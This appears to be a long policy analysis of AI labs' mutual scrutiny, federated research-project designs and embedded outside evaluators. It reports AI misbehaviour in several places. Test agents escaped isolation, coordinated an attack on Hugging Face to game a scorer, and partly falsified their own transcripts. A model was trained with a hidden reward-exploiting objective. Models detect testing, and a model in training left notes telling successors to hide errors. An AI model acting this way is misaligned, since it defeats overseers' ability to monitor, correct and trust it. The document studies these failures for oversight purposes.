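OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a repeat in 2026, but the deal may have fallen through. The news came from The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, described a legally binding agreement, still under negotiation in September, that would give each company access to the other's commercial models on condition that it kept no data. Two days later, Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and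 Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the companies had reached the contract stage and then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. Ehsan relied on a podcast's summary of the coverage, but the word "neared" in the original headline fits this version better than Rai's. None of these accounts describes a signed agreement.

### How many reviewers, and how much each can see

As an invented example, suppose a model has a dangerous flaw and five reviewers look for it, each with a 0.3 chance of finding it. If their chances are independent, the probability that all five miss it is 0.7^5, or about 0.17. The chance that at least one finds it is therefore about 0.83, compared with 0.3 for a single reviewer.

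Now suppose there is a 0.4 chance that all five share a blind spot and miss the flaw, perhaps because they learned the same methods and those methods can't detect it. Otherwise they do as well as before, so the overall chance of finding it falls to 0.6 × 0.83, or about 0.50. A single reviewer with deeper access and a 0.6 chance of finding it would now do better than the five together.

| Who looks for the flaw | Chance that someone finds it |
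|---|---|
| Five independent reviewers | 0.83 |
| Five reviewers who may share a blind spot | 0.50 |
| Ten reviewers who may share the same blind spot | 0.58 |
| One reviewer with deeper access | 0.60 |
| The five with a possible blind spot, plus one ordinary reviewer who uses different methods | 0.65 |
| The five with a possible blind spot, plus the one with deeper access | 0.80 |

The last two rows assume that the extra reviewer's chance is the same whether or not the others have the blind spot. Doubling the team to ten similar reviewers barely helps, and no number of them could get past 0.6. Adding one reviewer who works differently helps more than adding five similar ones, even if that reviewer has no better access. But if the chance of a blind spot were below about 0.28, the original five would do better than the single reviewer with deeper access.

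So the number of laboratories is a poor measure of how well they check each other. Five companies that query each other's released models with similar tests may catch fewer problems than one embedded evaluator at a monopoly who can read the training records. The best result in the table, apart from the ideal case of full independence, combines the two kinds of review. Many laboratories under a competent inspectorate could achieve this more easily than a monopoly, because the rivals would already exist, whereas a monopoly would have to choose to admit outside reviewers with different methods.

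### Secrecy, racing and shared methods

Competing companies also have secrets to protect. Ehsan, writing for investors, points out that a company that gives a rival privileged access shows its weak points to the competitor best placed to exploit them. The rival could also use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation, a practice known as distillation. If the rival warns of a danger in writing and the company releases the model anyway, the warning may be used in court to hold the company liable. Ehsan thinks a rule that applied to every company would remove the disadvantage of going first, but he also worries that two dominant companies could approve each other's models and use the arrangement to keep smaller companies out.

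An official inspector avoids most of these problems because the inspectorate has no competing product to sell. It therefore makes sense to give inspectors and independent reviewers the deepest access and let rivals test what is already on the market. This arrangement does not help alignment researchers who need to know a company's methods.

Pressure to race is a harder problem. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute index noted that between 2024 and 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses of their models, joining xAI and Mistral in seeking defence work. Competition may not be the only reason, but the reversals show that rivals can loosen their standards together as well as tighten them. Hadshar and Davidson think governments could feasibly regulate the worst effects of racing between western companies, for example by requiring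 a central body's approval before a company trains a much more capable model. If the same threshold stopped every company, none would lose its place by waiting. The rule would not bind laboratories in countries that hadn't signed up to it, but a western monopoly could not bind them either, and Hadshar and Davidson think centralising would probably intensify the race with China.

Having more laboratories raises the chance that one of them will spot a mistake, but also the chance that one of them will cause a disaster. If each of five laboratories had an independent 2 per cent chance of losing control of a catastrophic system, the chance that at least one would do so would be nearly 10 per cent. Many laboratories would therefore be safer overall than a monopoly only if each were much safer than the monopoly would be, and nobody has shown that mutual scrutiny has so large an effect.

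It would have less effect if the companies all tested in the same way, and there are signs that they do. *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* (Kumari, November 2026) reported that much of the testing still happened inside the companies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both combine automated tests with human attempts to break through a model's safeguards. That month Anthropic published a paper warning that tests built on single prompts may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops. A company that relied on such tests could miss the same flaw in a rival's model as in its own. In 2025 OpenAI remarked that many of Anthropic's tests were closely aligned with its own research agenda. Independent evaluators could bring other methods, but *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) found widespread questions about their independence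 and the quality of their science. Real laboratories are probably closer to the 0.50 in the table than to the 0.83, though nobody has measured it.

Finally, inspectors may see a great deal but be unable to share it. Future of Life Institute's *Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises one example, the European Union's code of practice for AI companies. Companies that sign it must have independent external evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, unless a model is already proven comparably safe or they can't find evaluators after a reasonable effort. The evaluators should get adequate access, which can include a model's internal activations and written reasoning, but they must follow strict security and confidentiality rules. Alignment researchers elsewhere may therefore learn little from their work.

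Inspectors of a single project would face similar and probably stricter rules. With several laboratories, an inspector who finds a problem at one can at least look for it at the next without revealing where it first appeared. Once a model is on sale, rivals and academics can also test whether the inspector was right to approve it, though they can't test a model that a company uses only internally.

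## The case for one project made of several independent laboratories

A single international project could divide its work among laboratories that each choose their own scientific direction. The laboratories in such a federated project would share an owner, so they would not race each other commercially, but they would still be rivals who could find each other's mistakes.

These rivals could also examine each other's models much more closely than competing companies do. In their 2025 exercise, OpenAI and Anthropic had only black-box access to each other's models. Two laboratories in the same project could exchange weights, training records and even staff without helping a competitor. Probably the best argument for a federated project is that its reviewers would have deep access and also use different methods.

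Oppenheimer's 1947 plan for half a dozen atomic laboratories was an early version of the idea. Modern versions differ mainly in how easily a laboratory could keep disagreeing with its funders. That depends on who sets its budget, who decides what it may publish, and who may inspect it.

### Four proposals

Hausenloy and colleagues give only one sentence to MAGIC's fallback, the network of fewer than ten laboratories. They add that researchers can work remotely, so they don't all need to move to one site. They don't explain who would divide the money and computing power, or whether one laboratory could read another's results. MAGIC's secrecy rules would presumably still apply, and it would select staff for expertise, freedom from conflicts of interest, security and international balance.

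MAGIC's mandate would also limit the laboratories' independence, because it is to replace today's opaque models with systems whose behaviour stays within known bounds. One approach Hausenloy and colleagues mention is "Cognitive Emulations", which would limit a system by making it imitate human-like reasoning. Conjecture, the company where Miotti then worked, promoted this approach. A laboratory that thought models like today's could be made safe might have trouble getting a place in the network.

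*AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023) describes such a network more fully. It proposes that a group of democracies fund laboratories to build defences against "rogue AIs", meaning powerful systems that pursue harmful goals. The laboratories would be non-profits, independent of the governments that paid for most of their work. An umbrella organisation would coordinate them, set safety standards, and perhaps pool computing power and part of the funding. Bengio told a US advisory committee that they would resemble academic laboratories, except that their research would be classified and shared only within the network.

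He did not propose a monopoly. The network was meant as a "Plan B" in case regulation failed to stop someone from building a dangerous system. But his reasons for wanting several laboratories would apply to a monopoly too:

- If democracy collapsed in one member country, the others would have AI of comparable power.
- Research does better when groups pursue different approaches independently and tell each other what they find. The early advances in deep learning came from just a few laboratories.
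- If one laboratory lost control of a system, that system would face several others at least as capable.

The last reason only works if the laboratories share enough to remain about equally capable. But sharing also spreads mistakes. If every laboratory had adopted the training method that caused the first system to go rogue, the defending systems might have the same fault. Bengio hopes for a balance of cooperation and mild competition, but he doesn't say what, if anything, the laboratories should keep from each other. This balance would be hard to set in advance, because nobody knows which shared method will turn out to be faulty.

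Bengio rejects for-profit laboratories because a company would keep its best discoveries to itself, and because a safer AI, such as one that cannot act on its own, has fewer commercial uses. He also worries that a government funding the work might want the technology for military or economic dominance, or to use against its political opponents at home. He proposes negotiating the funding among several democracies, so that the laboratories can jointly rule out such aims. This may stop a government from misusing the network, but it wouldn't stop the umbrella organisation from dropping a laboratory whose approach it disliked. Two years later, in *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) still counted the concentration of power among the main catastrophic risks.

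Outsiders would see little of the network's work. Bengio thinks publishing defensive methods would help attackers get around them. The network would pass on discoveries with safe uses, such as in medicine, and would probably share some safety methods with every country. An alignment researcher elsewhere might therefore receive a method without the experiments that showed where it fails.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes keeping the variety of research inside one organisation, with a team for each alignment agenda. The teams would meet regularly to compare results, and could merge if one direction looked especially promising. She leaves the choice of agendas to the board, the safety teams, the project's leaders and a division that handles geopolitics.

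These teams would be the easiest rivals to set up, but also the easiest to lose. A project most needs a second team when it gets a promising result, because people committed to another approach have the best reason to look for flaws in it. They lose that reason if they have just joined the winning team. Hastings-Woodhouse does place technology for checking compliance with AI treaties outside the core project. This work is less sensitive, so a national laboratory could develop it with lighter security clearances and foreign partners. Some alignment research could perhaps also be done outside the core project, if it didn't need the most capable models.

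### What a "CERN for AI" would be

People use this name for different institutions. Chatham House, a British policy institute, discusses a version that would study AI safety and leave companies to build the frontier models. It would need special access to the companies' models and training data, and would depend on the companies for information unless the law forced them to share it. It might also draw safety researchers away from the companies where they can observe the risks directly. This version would be a large, well-funded outside reviewer, so it would supplement inspected laboratories rather than be a federated project.

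The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, wants a European institution that would build frontier models itself. The institution would not have a monopoly either, but the Centre's plans give the most detail on how one institution might support several research agendas. *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, argues that private companies mostly copy each other's strategies, so their attempts to make AI trustworthy are likely to fail together. It proposes that the institution make three to ten separate research bets on neglected approaches. One might be to prove mathematically that a system cannot break set limits, and another to study the computations inside existing models.

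The institution's leaders would divide the computing power among these programmes, and there might not be enough for all of them. Juijn and colleagues budgeted about €31.5 billion over three years, which would pay for 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips" on at most five campuses. They estimated that 40,000 of these chips could train a model as large as those the leading companies were then developing. Five programmes could therefore train models of that size at the same time. If there were ten, the leaders would have to choose five to wait.

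The same authors want most of the researchers in one place because AI talent is scarce. They concede that a decentralised institution could have more diverse opinions and be more willing to experiment. This is awkward for them, because their main scientific argument for the plan is that everyone else is trying the same thing.

In *Building CERN for AI*, Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025) also propose rules that would give each programme some protection. A programme director would spend three months refining and defending a plan with help from independent experts. If the leadership approved it, the programme would run for five to seven years, and the director would have wide freedom to award grants and choose partners. The institution could count as a success even if only about a tenth of its programmes met their goals. At least a quarter of its computing power and staff spending would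 go to foundational research, because the money might otherwise shift towards projects with quick results.

Member governments would set strategy and appoint the executive director, but would have little say over individual programmes, because they might favour projects that helped their own industries. The executive director could overrule or dismiss the other leaders. So the programmes would be fairly well shielded from politicians but much less from their own management. The guaranteed quarter would protect foundational research as a whole, but the leaders could spend all of it on a single approach.

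Outsiders would have more access here than in the other designs. Universities and companies could take part in less sensitive programmes, while sensitive ones would use in-house teams and involve very few outsiders. A director who hid information without a clear security reason could lose the programme. Petropoulos and colleagues also want public safety assessments and disclosure of the capabilities of models still in training. Juijn and colleagues put interpretability research, the study of a model's inner workings, in the open part of the institution, but any model that passed a risk threshold would move to the secure part. Outside researchers could then lose access to a line of models just as it became dangerous.

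| Design | Who sets budgets | Who decides on publication | Who may enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC's network of laboratories | Not specified | MAGIC, after vetting the research | Selected staff who pass security checks |
| Network of non-profit laboratories | Governments provide most of the money; an umbrella body may pool part of it | The network, which keeps most results inside | Not specified; members share results with each other |
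| One team per research agenda | Not specified; board, leaders and safety teams choose the agendas | Not specified for the teams | Staff, contractors, the board and auditors |
| European "CERN for AI" | The institution's leaders, with a quarter reserved for foundational research | Open by default, with exceptions for security | Partners in less sensitive programmes, very few outsiders in the rest |

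### ATLAS and CMS

Twelve European countries founded CERN by treaty in 1954. In the Science|Business article *The European Commission is playing with words*, Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, who lead a confederation of European AI laboratories, attribute its success partly to its treaty, its purely public funding and its ability to plan decades ahead. They also credit its concentration of equipment and talent in one place, and the fact that many of its researchers come for a time and then return to their home institutions. They think the European Commission has borrowed CERN's name for supercomputers and research grants that have none of these features. The Centre for Future Generations is more hopeful that RAISE, a research council the Commission is planning, could become the research hub of a CERN for AI if the Commission designs it properly.

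CERN's most useful lesson for a federated project is the relationship between its two largest experiments, ATLAS and CMS. CERN employs fewer than 3,000 staff, but well over 10,000 researchers use its facilities, and universities and institutes elsewhere pay most of them. ATLAS and CMS each have around 6,000 members, including engineers and students, from more than 150 institutions. Each collaboration chooses its own leaders, and outside funding agencies paid for most of both detectors. A CERN director who disliked one team's findings could not simply stop its members' salaries.

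Both teams used the same accelerator to search for the Higgs boson, a particle predicted in 1964, but they had different detectors and analyzed their data separately. In 2012 the CMS team hid the part of its new data where the particle might appear until it had fixed its rules for selecting events, so that nobody could adjust the rules to produce a discovery. ATLAS took similar precautions. The teams were not supposed to exchange results before they announced them on 4 July. CMS reported a new particle with a mass of about 125.3 gigaelectronvolts and ATLAS reported one of about 126.5, close enough to be the same particle given the uncertainties. Each result was strong by itself, but the agreement made it very unlikely that a fault in one detector had produced the signal.

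Independent teams can still be misled at the same time. In December 2015 ATLAS and CMS, the two CERN teams that had discovered the Higgs boson, both reported hints of another particle about six times as heavy. The hints were due to chance, and by August 2016 they had disappeared as more data came in. The teams also share an accelerator, much of their theory and some simulation software, so a mistake in any of these could affect both.

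CERN's management did limit the competition. In the early 1990s, physicists proposed four designs for large general-purpose detectors. Two of the groups merged to form ATLAS, and CERN approved ATLAS and CMS but not the remaining design. Although it was a single host, CERN kept two detectors, at great expense, so that each could check the other. This is encouraging for a federated AI project, but particle physicists already agreed that a discovery needs a second experiment to confirm it. Alignment researchers have no such agreed test, so two AI laboratories could measure the same good behaviour in a model and still disagree about whether it shows that the model is safe.

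The treaty also bars CERN from military work and requires that its results "shall be published or otherwise made generally available". CERN can safely follow this rule because nobody can do much harm with a record of particle collisions. An AI project that hosted visiting researchers as CERN does would give thousands of people some access to dangerous models before they returned home. It could require security clearances and keep the weights on its own computers, but the visitors would add little to public scrutiny if they couldn't discuss what they had found.

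CERN's council could be easier to copy. According to Chatham House, each member state sends one delegate from government and one from science, and has a single vote. Petropoulos and colleagues prefer a board of political representatives, with votes partly weighted by what each country pays, because they think a board that only looked neutral would invite hidden influence. This may be realistic, but a board that included scientists would be better able to recognise a bad scientific excuse for closing a rival programme.

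### Los Alamos and Livermore

American nuclear weapons laboratories have competed without CERN's openness. The US government opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, after the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence argued that Los Alamos needed competition. Both laboratories have designed warheads ever since, and the same government funds them both, today through the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy.

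Their reviews of each other became more important after 1992, when the United States stopped explosive nuclear testing and neither laboratory could settle an argument about a warhead by testing it. Each now depends more on the other's designers to check its calculations and experiments, and these reviewers have the clearances and classified data to do this properly. This is much closer to deep access than anything OpenAI and Anthropic gave each other.

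At the request of Congress, the US National Academies examined the arrangement in a 2015 study, *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories*. The study found that peer review was working well but design competition was not. Since the end of the Cold War, the laboratories had mostly competed on paper, without carrying rival designs through to finished weapons. To keep the designers' skills in use, the study recommended a series of competitions in which the laboratories would design, build and test prototypes. The tests would not involve a nuclear explosion, and the prototypes would never enter the stockpile.

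This finding matters for a federated AI project because it suggests that one owner can preserve review for decades while letting competition fade. Because each large training run is so expensive, the project might have one laboratory train the main model and ask the others to check it. The checkers might do good work for some years, but they would gradually lose the experience of building such models. The Acheson-Lilienthal report warned of this danger in a body that only polices. To avoid it, the project would have to pay for some models it never intended to use, as the National Academies recommended for warheads.

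The public has little way to check any of this. A physicist without a clearance can read the published study but not the reviews it praises. The weapons laboratories are therefore evidence that rivals can examine each other's secrets, but not that such rivalry makes a project open.

A separate laboratory also has no guarantee that anyone in power will listen to it. Hastings-Woodhouse recalls that in 1945 a panel of four physicists advised the committee that considered how to use the atomic bomb, but had no vote on it. The panel supported using the bomb against Japan. Many Manhattan Project scientists disagreed, and some protested in the Franck Report and the Szilard Petition. Both came largely from the project's laboratory in Chicago. Its distance from the bomb's designers at Los Alamos may have made it easier to object, but the objections did not change the decision.

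### Protecting the rivals from their owner

The main objection to a federated project is that whoever funds the rival laboratories can also merge or close them. A funder might do this without wishing to silence critics, because two teams working on the same problem look like waste to a finance ministry, especially once one is ahead. In 2007 American officials chose a Livermore design for a new warhead over one from Los Alamos, and Congress then cut off the money before anyone had built it.

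A monopoly would make the closure of a research team more serious. When a company drops a team, its members can try another company, but if a federated project with a monopoly did so, no other employer could legally offer them a frontier model to work on. Staff would know this when deciding how hard to criticise an approach the project's leaders favoured. All the laboratories would also share an interest in the project's survival, so they might be slow to report a flaw that could shut it down.

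Separate budgets would help, particularly if they covered computing power. A laboratory that can pay its staff but has no chips cannot test its ideas on a large model. Suppose a project has five laboratories and 100,000 chips, and its treaty guarantees each laboratory 10,000. The leaders could assign the other 50,000 as they liked, so one promising laboratory could have up to 60,000 while the other four could always run their own experiments. If training speed is proportional to the number of chips, the largest training run would take about two-thirds longer than it would with all 100,000. A project with a secure monopoly could accept this delay, but one that feared a secret competitor might not.

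The laboratories could also have different funders, as ATLAS and CMS do. If Japan mainly funded one laboratory and Germany another, the central leadership alone could not close either. The laboratories might then start to serve national interests, the danger Petropoulos and colleagues want to avoid by keeping governments away from programme funding. That risk may be worth taking, since the project's own managers would at least find it hard to silence a laboratory with a foreign funder.

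Fixed terms would stop the leaders from closing a laboratory as soon as it became inconvenient. The five to seven years that Petropoulos and colleagues propose would give an unpopular approach time to produce results, although a director near the end of a term would have reason to please whoever decides on renewal. Staggered terms would at least prevent one set of leaders from replacing every laboratory at once. Because AI changes so quickly, a fixed term could also tie up scarce chips for years in an approach that has failed. A treaty could allow early closure but require a large majority of member states to agree to it and publish their reasons.

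Publication rights are harder to write, because CERN's rule would be reckless for frontier models and a general exception for security could cover almost anything. If the project's leaders decided what fell under the exception, they could use it against a laboratory that criticised them. As a compromise, each laboratory could have the right to publish its conclusions about another's work within a fixed time, even when the evidence had to stay secret. The public would learn that one laboratory considered a model unsafe, and member governments would receive the full report. Petropoulos and colleagues propose a similar right for an advisory board, which would audit the institution and publish parts of its findings without interference from management. Giving this right to the laboratories would matter more, because they would have the staff and computing power to repeat the experiments.

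## What outside reviewers can see and find at today's AI companies

Today's AI companies mostly decide what outside reviewers may see. An experiment by researchers at Anthropic gives some idea of how much this matters. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a language model a bad objective and then asked four teams to find it (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025).

The objective involved reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to give better ones. Reward models make mistakes that a language model can learn to exploit. The researchers first trained their model on invented documents about such mistakes, for example giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these supposed mistakes. It also exploited others that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that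 it had learned a general aim of getting high scores.

The teams knew none of this. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and did not find it. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, trying to trick the model into revealing the objective, and using sparse autoencoders, which break down a model's internal activity into pieces that people can try to interpret.

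This is good but limited evidence for deep access. Only one team had black-box access, and it lacked both the weights and the data, so we can't tell which of the two it needed. The training data was also an unusually good place to look because it contained the invented documents about reward models. If a model picked up a bad objective by accident, its training data might contain no such documents.

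Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access was insufficient for a rigorous audit, and the experiment fits their view. They also thought companies could grant deeper access with little risk if they combined technical, physical and legal protections. One such protection is having auditors work on the company's premises, which companies began to try in 2026.

### When reviewers get access, and for how long

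Until recently, outside reviewers often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough. First, a model could do serious harm while only the company's staff are using it, perhaps long before release. Second, many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Third, models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them.

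This last problem has made black-box results less reliable than they were when Casper and colleagues wrote. Huo quotes Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who warned that researchers are losing the ability to test how models behave when the models think nobody is watching. But Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told her that testers now have fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on their tasks in pursuit of some very long-term goal. So tests can still settle some questions, though Mallen also finds it very hard to show that a result holds outside the situation they tested.

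Reviewers also need to keep some secrets from the company, since a developer that sees the test questions in advance could train its model to pass them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes some ways to prevent this. MLCommons, which runs a safety benchmark called AILuminate, keeps sets of questions in reserve so it can rotate them. Three Google DeepMind researchers wrote that in one recent arrangement "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". They expect this guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by governments. Such secrecy should make black-box results more trustworthy, but it doesn't help a reviewer who needs to read the training records.

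Outside testing can go wrong. In August 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two of its external testing partners had found incidents in which models acted beyond the intended limits of a test. Such tests sometimes use lowered safeguards because testers want to know what a model can do when unrestricted. Companies therefore have a legitimate reason to control how reviewers use their models, although they also have less legitimate ones.

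Most reviewers also have little time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models know about biology, had an agreement to test OpenAI's Astra model for five business days before its release but got four, according to Huo. It had to reduce the scope of its work. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told Huo that companies often give outside evaluators only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

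The public often learns little about these tests. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI named the American and British AI safety institutes and three private laboratories as testers of its models, and said it reported their findings where possible and relevant. Another answer in the survey was that the company used outside organisations but preferred not to identify them.

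### Three outsiders investigate the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let three outsiders study how the agents had behaved: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, who worked with them under contract to METR.

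Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI twice extended their investigation after they raised problems with the data. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit to its premises at the end of July. When they questioned how it had put together the data it showed them, it invited them back for two more days to clear this up. Their second report noted that the data were still incomplete, so OpenAI hosted them for another two days and gave them a fuller set.

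By the end, the reviewers had a copy of the agents' message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts of what individual agents had done. The transcripts included the agents' raw "chain of thought", the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. The extra visits helped the reviewers understand what they were reading. They first thought a term on the message board meant a phase of some project, and learned only on the third visit that it was the name of an agent that had organised much of the work.

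Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. Faults in the test had given many of the agents impossible tasks, so they looked for a general way to fool the scorer. Within hours they found one that would apparently have worked, but they kept looking because they wrongly believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating.

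The reviewers could also work out how the agents organised themselves. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board during its active periods. Of 30 agents the reviewers picked at random, nine had received work from this organiser, directly or through other agents. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task and joined it anyway. The version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the forum LessWrong quotes one agent that called the activity malicious and took no part.

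The most worrying discovery for auditors is probably that the agents extensively researched how to falsify their own transcripts. They managed small falsifications in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts that the reviewers evaluated. Auditors with deep access spend much of their time reading such records, which are poor evidence if the model under examination can alter them.

Nobody could have found any of this by questioning a released model. One of the models was internal and unavailable to the public, and the important evidence was in messages and reasoning that only OpenAI held. The investigation demonstrates the value of deep access better than Anthropic's experiment does, because nobody had planted anything for the reviewers to find.

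How much the reviewers added to OpenAI's own account is less clear. OpenAI published a separate report that drew partly on their work, so some of what the company disclosed may have come from them. The reviewers didn't see that report before publication, and their remit didn't include checking its claims. It also excluded how OpenAI had run its own investigation, what it planned to fix, what had gone wrong in earlier training, and how agents later compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. So although the public got an independent reading of a large set of records, nobody independent checked whether OpenAI had responded well.

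The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to go further, tracing misbehaviour to particular training runs, if possible, and judging whether the developer's planned fixes would address the causes. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, so the three people who spent six days on site could not have done it.

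The reviewers had too many transcripts to read in the time available, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Greenblatt's later remark that these agents' results were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand. If the agents ran on OpenAI's models, as seems likely given the free credits, the reviewers were partly relying on the company's products to investigate those same products.

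METR took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms. The reviewers' private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed them to publish only 30, so they paraphrased others. They stated at the top of the published report that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

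OpenAI also commented on the draft's structure, emphasis and tone, and the reviewers made changes in response. They stand by their conclusions, but in an unusually honest footnote they admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. All voluntary access has this problem, because even an unpaid reviewer has a reason to be gentle if they need an invitation next time.

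One LessWrong reader blamed OpenAI for setting such restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, and suggested that the law should require it after serious enough incidents.

### The promise of employee-like access

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly promised the same, with what he called "employee-like access". This is some support for Hadshar and Davidson's hope that rival companies will compete to look responsible, a pressure that a monopoly would not face.

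Apollo Research welcomed the pledges but warned that their effect would depend on how the companies carried them out. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims, then report publicly. It also warns that this may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources, or if their findings have little influence on what the company decides to build next.

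Anthropic moved first, announcing that staff from Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would test its safeguards and assess whether its models behave in line with human values. Huo reported that they would have employee-like access. CNBC (2026) reported that Anthropic would pay for the work because it was urgent, though the company thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a common pool. Anthropic also acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

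Accenture already has a separate agreement with Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses. Neither company mentioned this possible conflict of interest in its press release, according to Huo. Accenture earns money when customers trust Claude, so it is an odd choice to tell the public whether to trust it. Anthropic was also talking to METR and other non-profits about trying out parts of an embedded evaluation, which the non-profits would pay for themselves.

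### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November 2026. It named four outside groups with quite different jobs: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce, a non-profit that studies how models behave, and Goodfire, which studies their internal computations, were new to this kind of work at OpenAI.

| Reviewer | What it will examine | What OpenAI will let it see |
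|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them | Relevant code and data, training results, earlier versions of models, selected staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts, monitoring records |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are any good | A handful of models, selected tests and their results, safety documents, selected staff |
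| Goodfire | Problems that show up inside a model during training | The internals of models in training |

Apollo's agreement is the most detailed. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for what it calls subversion, in which a model tries to weaken its own alignment or that of the models that will replace it. There is already reason to look, since UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, while still in training, began leaving notes that advised its future versions to hide errors from users.

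Apollo will test four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that models do not show it under demanding tests, that no model has attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. For this work, Apollo can see the rewards a model received in training and the model's written reasoning. If a model planned to fool its monitors, Apollo could check whether training had rewarded that behaviour, which a test of the finished model couldn't establish.

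OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for technical reasons or to protect security or its intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it looks bad. It also chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, though Apollo can suggest names. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that if any other employee approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

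Apollo will publish two reports. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces many of the terms in his newsletter thezvi, including an unusual rule that Apollo can publish what employees tell its team only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week in March, but the records don't show this and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can't publish it. Apollo can still report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions.

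METR's first assessment covers a single training run. OpenAI says this is its largest so far to use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. METR will choose its own priorities, design its own experiments, and look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a broader survey of misaligned behaviour. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring systems, depends on agreement about its scope.

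Transluce describes the terms of its assessment in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff, each approved by OpenAI, will spend six weeks on site from early December. They will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI uses, and can read the models' raw reasoning. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI will decide whether to grant it. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused, so readers should at least be able to see the gaps in Transluce's access.

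OpenAI will see Transluce's report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction, because one of the main arguments for embedded evaluators is that such models may be dangerous before the public uses them. If METR had worked under this rule in the summer, it couldn't have told the public what OpenAI's internal model did to Hugging Face.

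The full version of Transluce's report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access or redaction. The committee's members will learn more than the public, but they share responsibility for the company. A longer assessment with broader access, lasting about eight weeks, should follow in early 2027.

Goodfire's role is closer to consultancy. Its staff will help monitor training runs and fix unwanted behaviour, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. He also passes on a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it probably doesn't count as independent scrutiny.

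### What the agreements leave out

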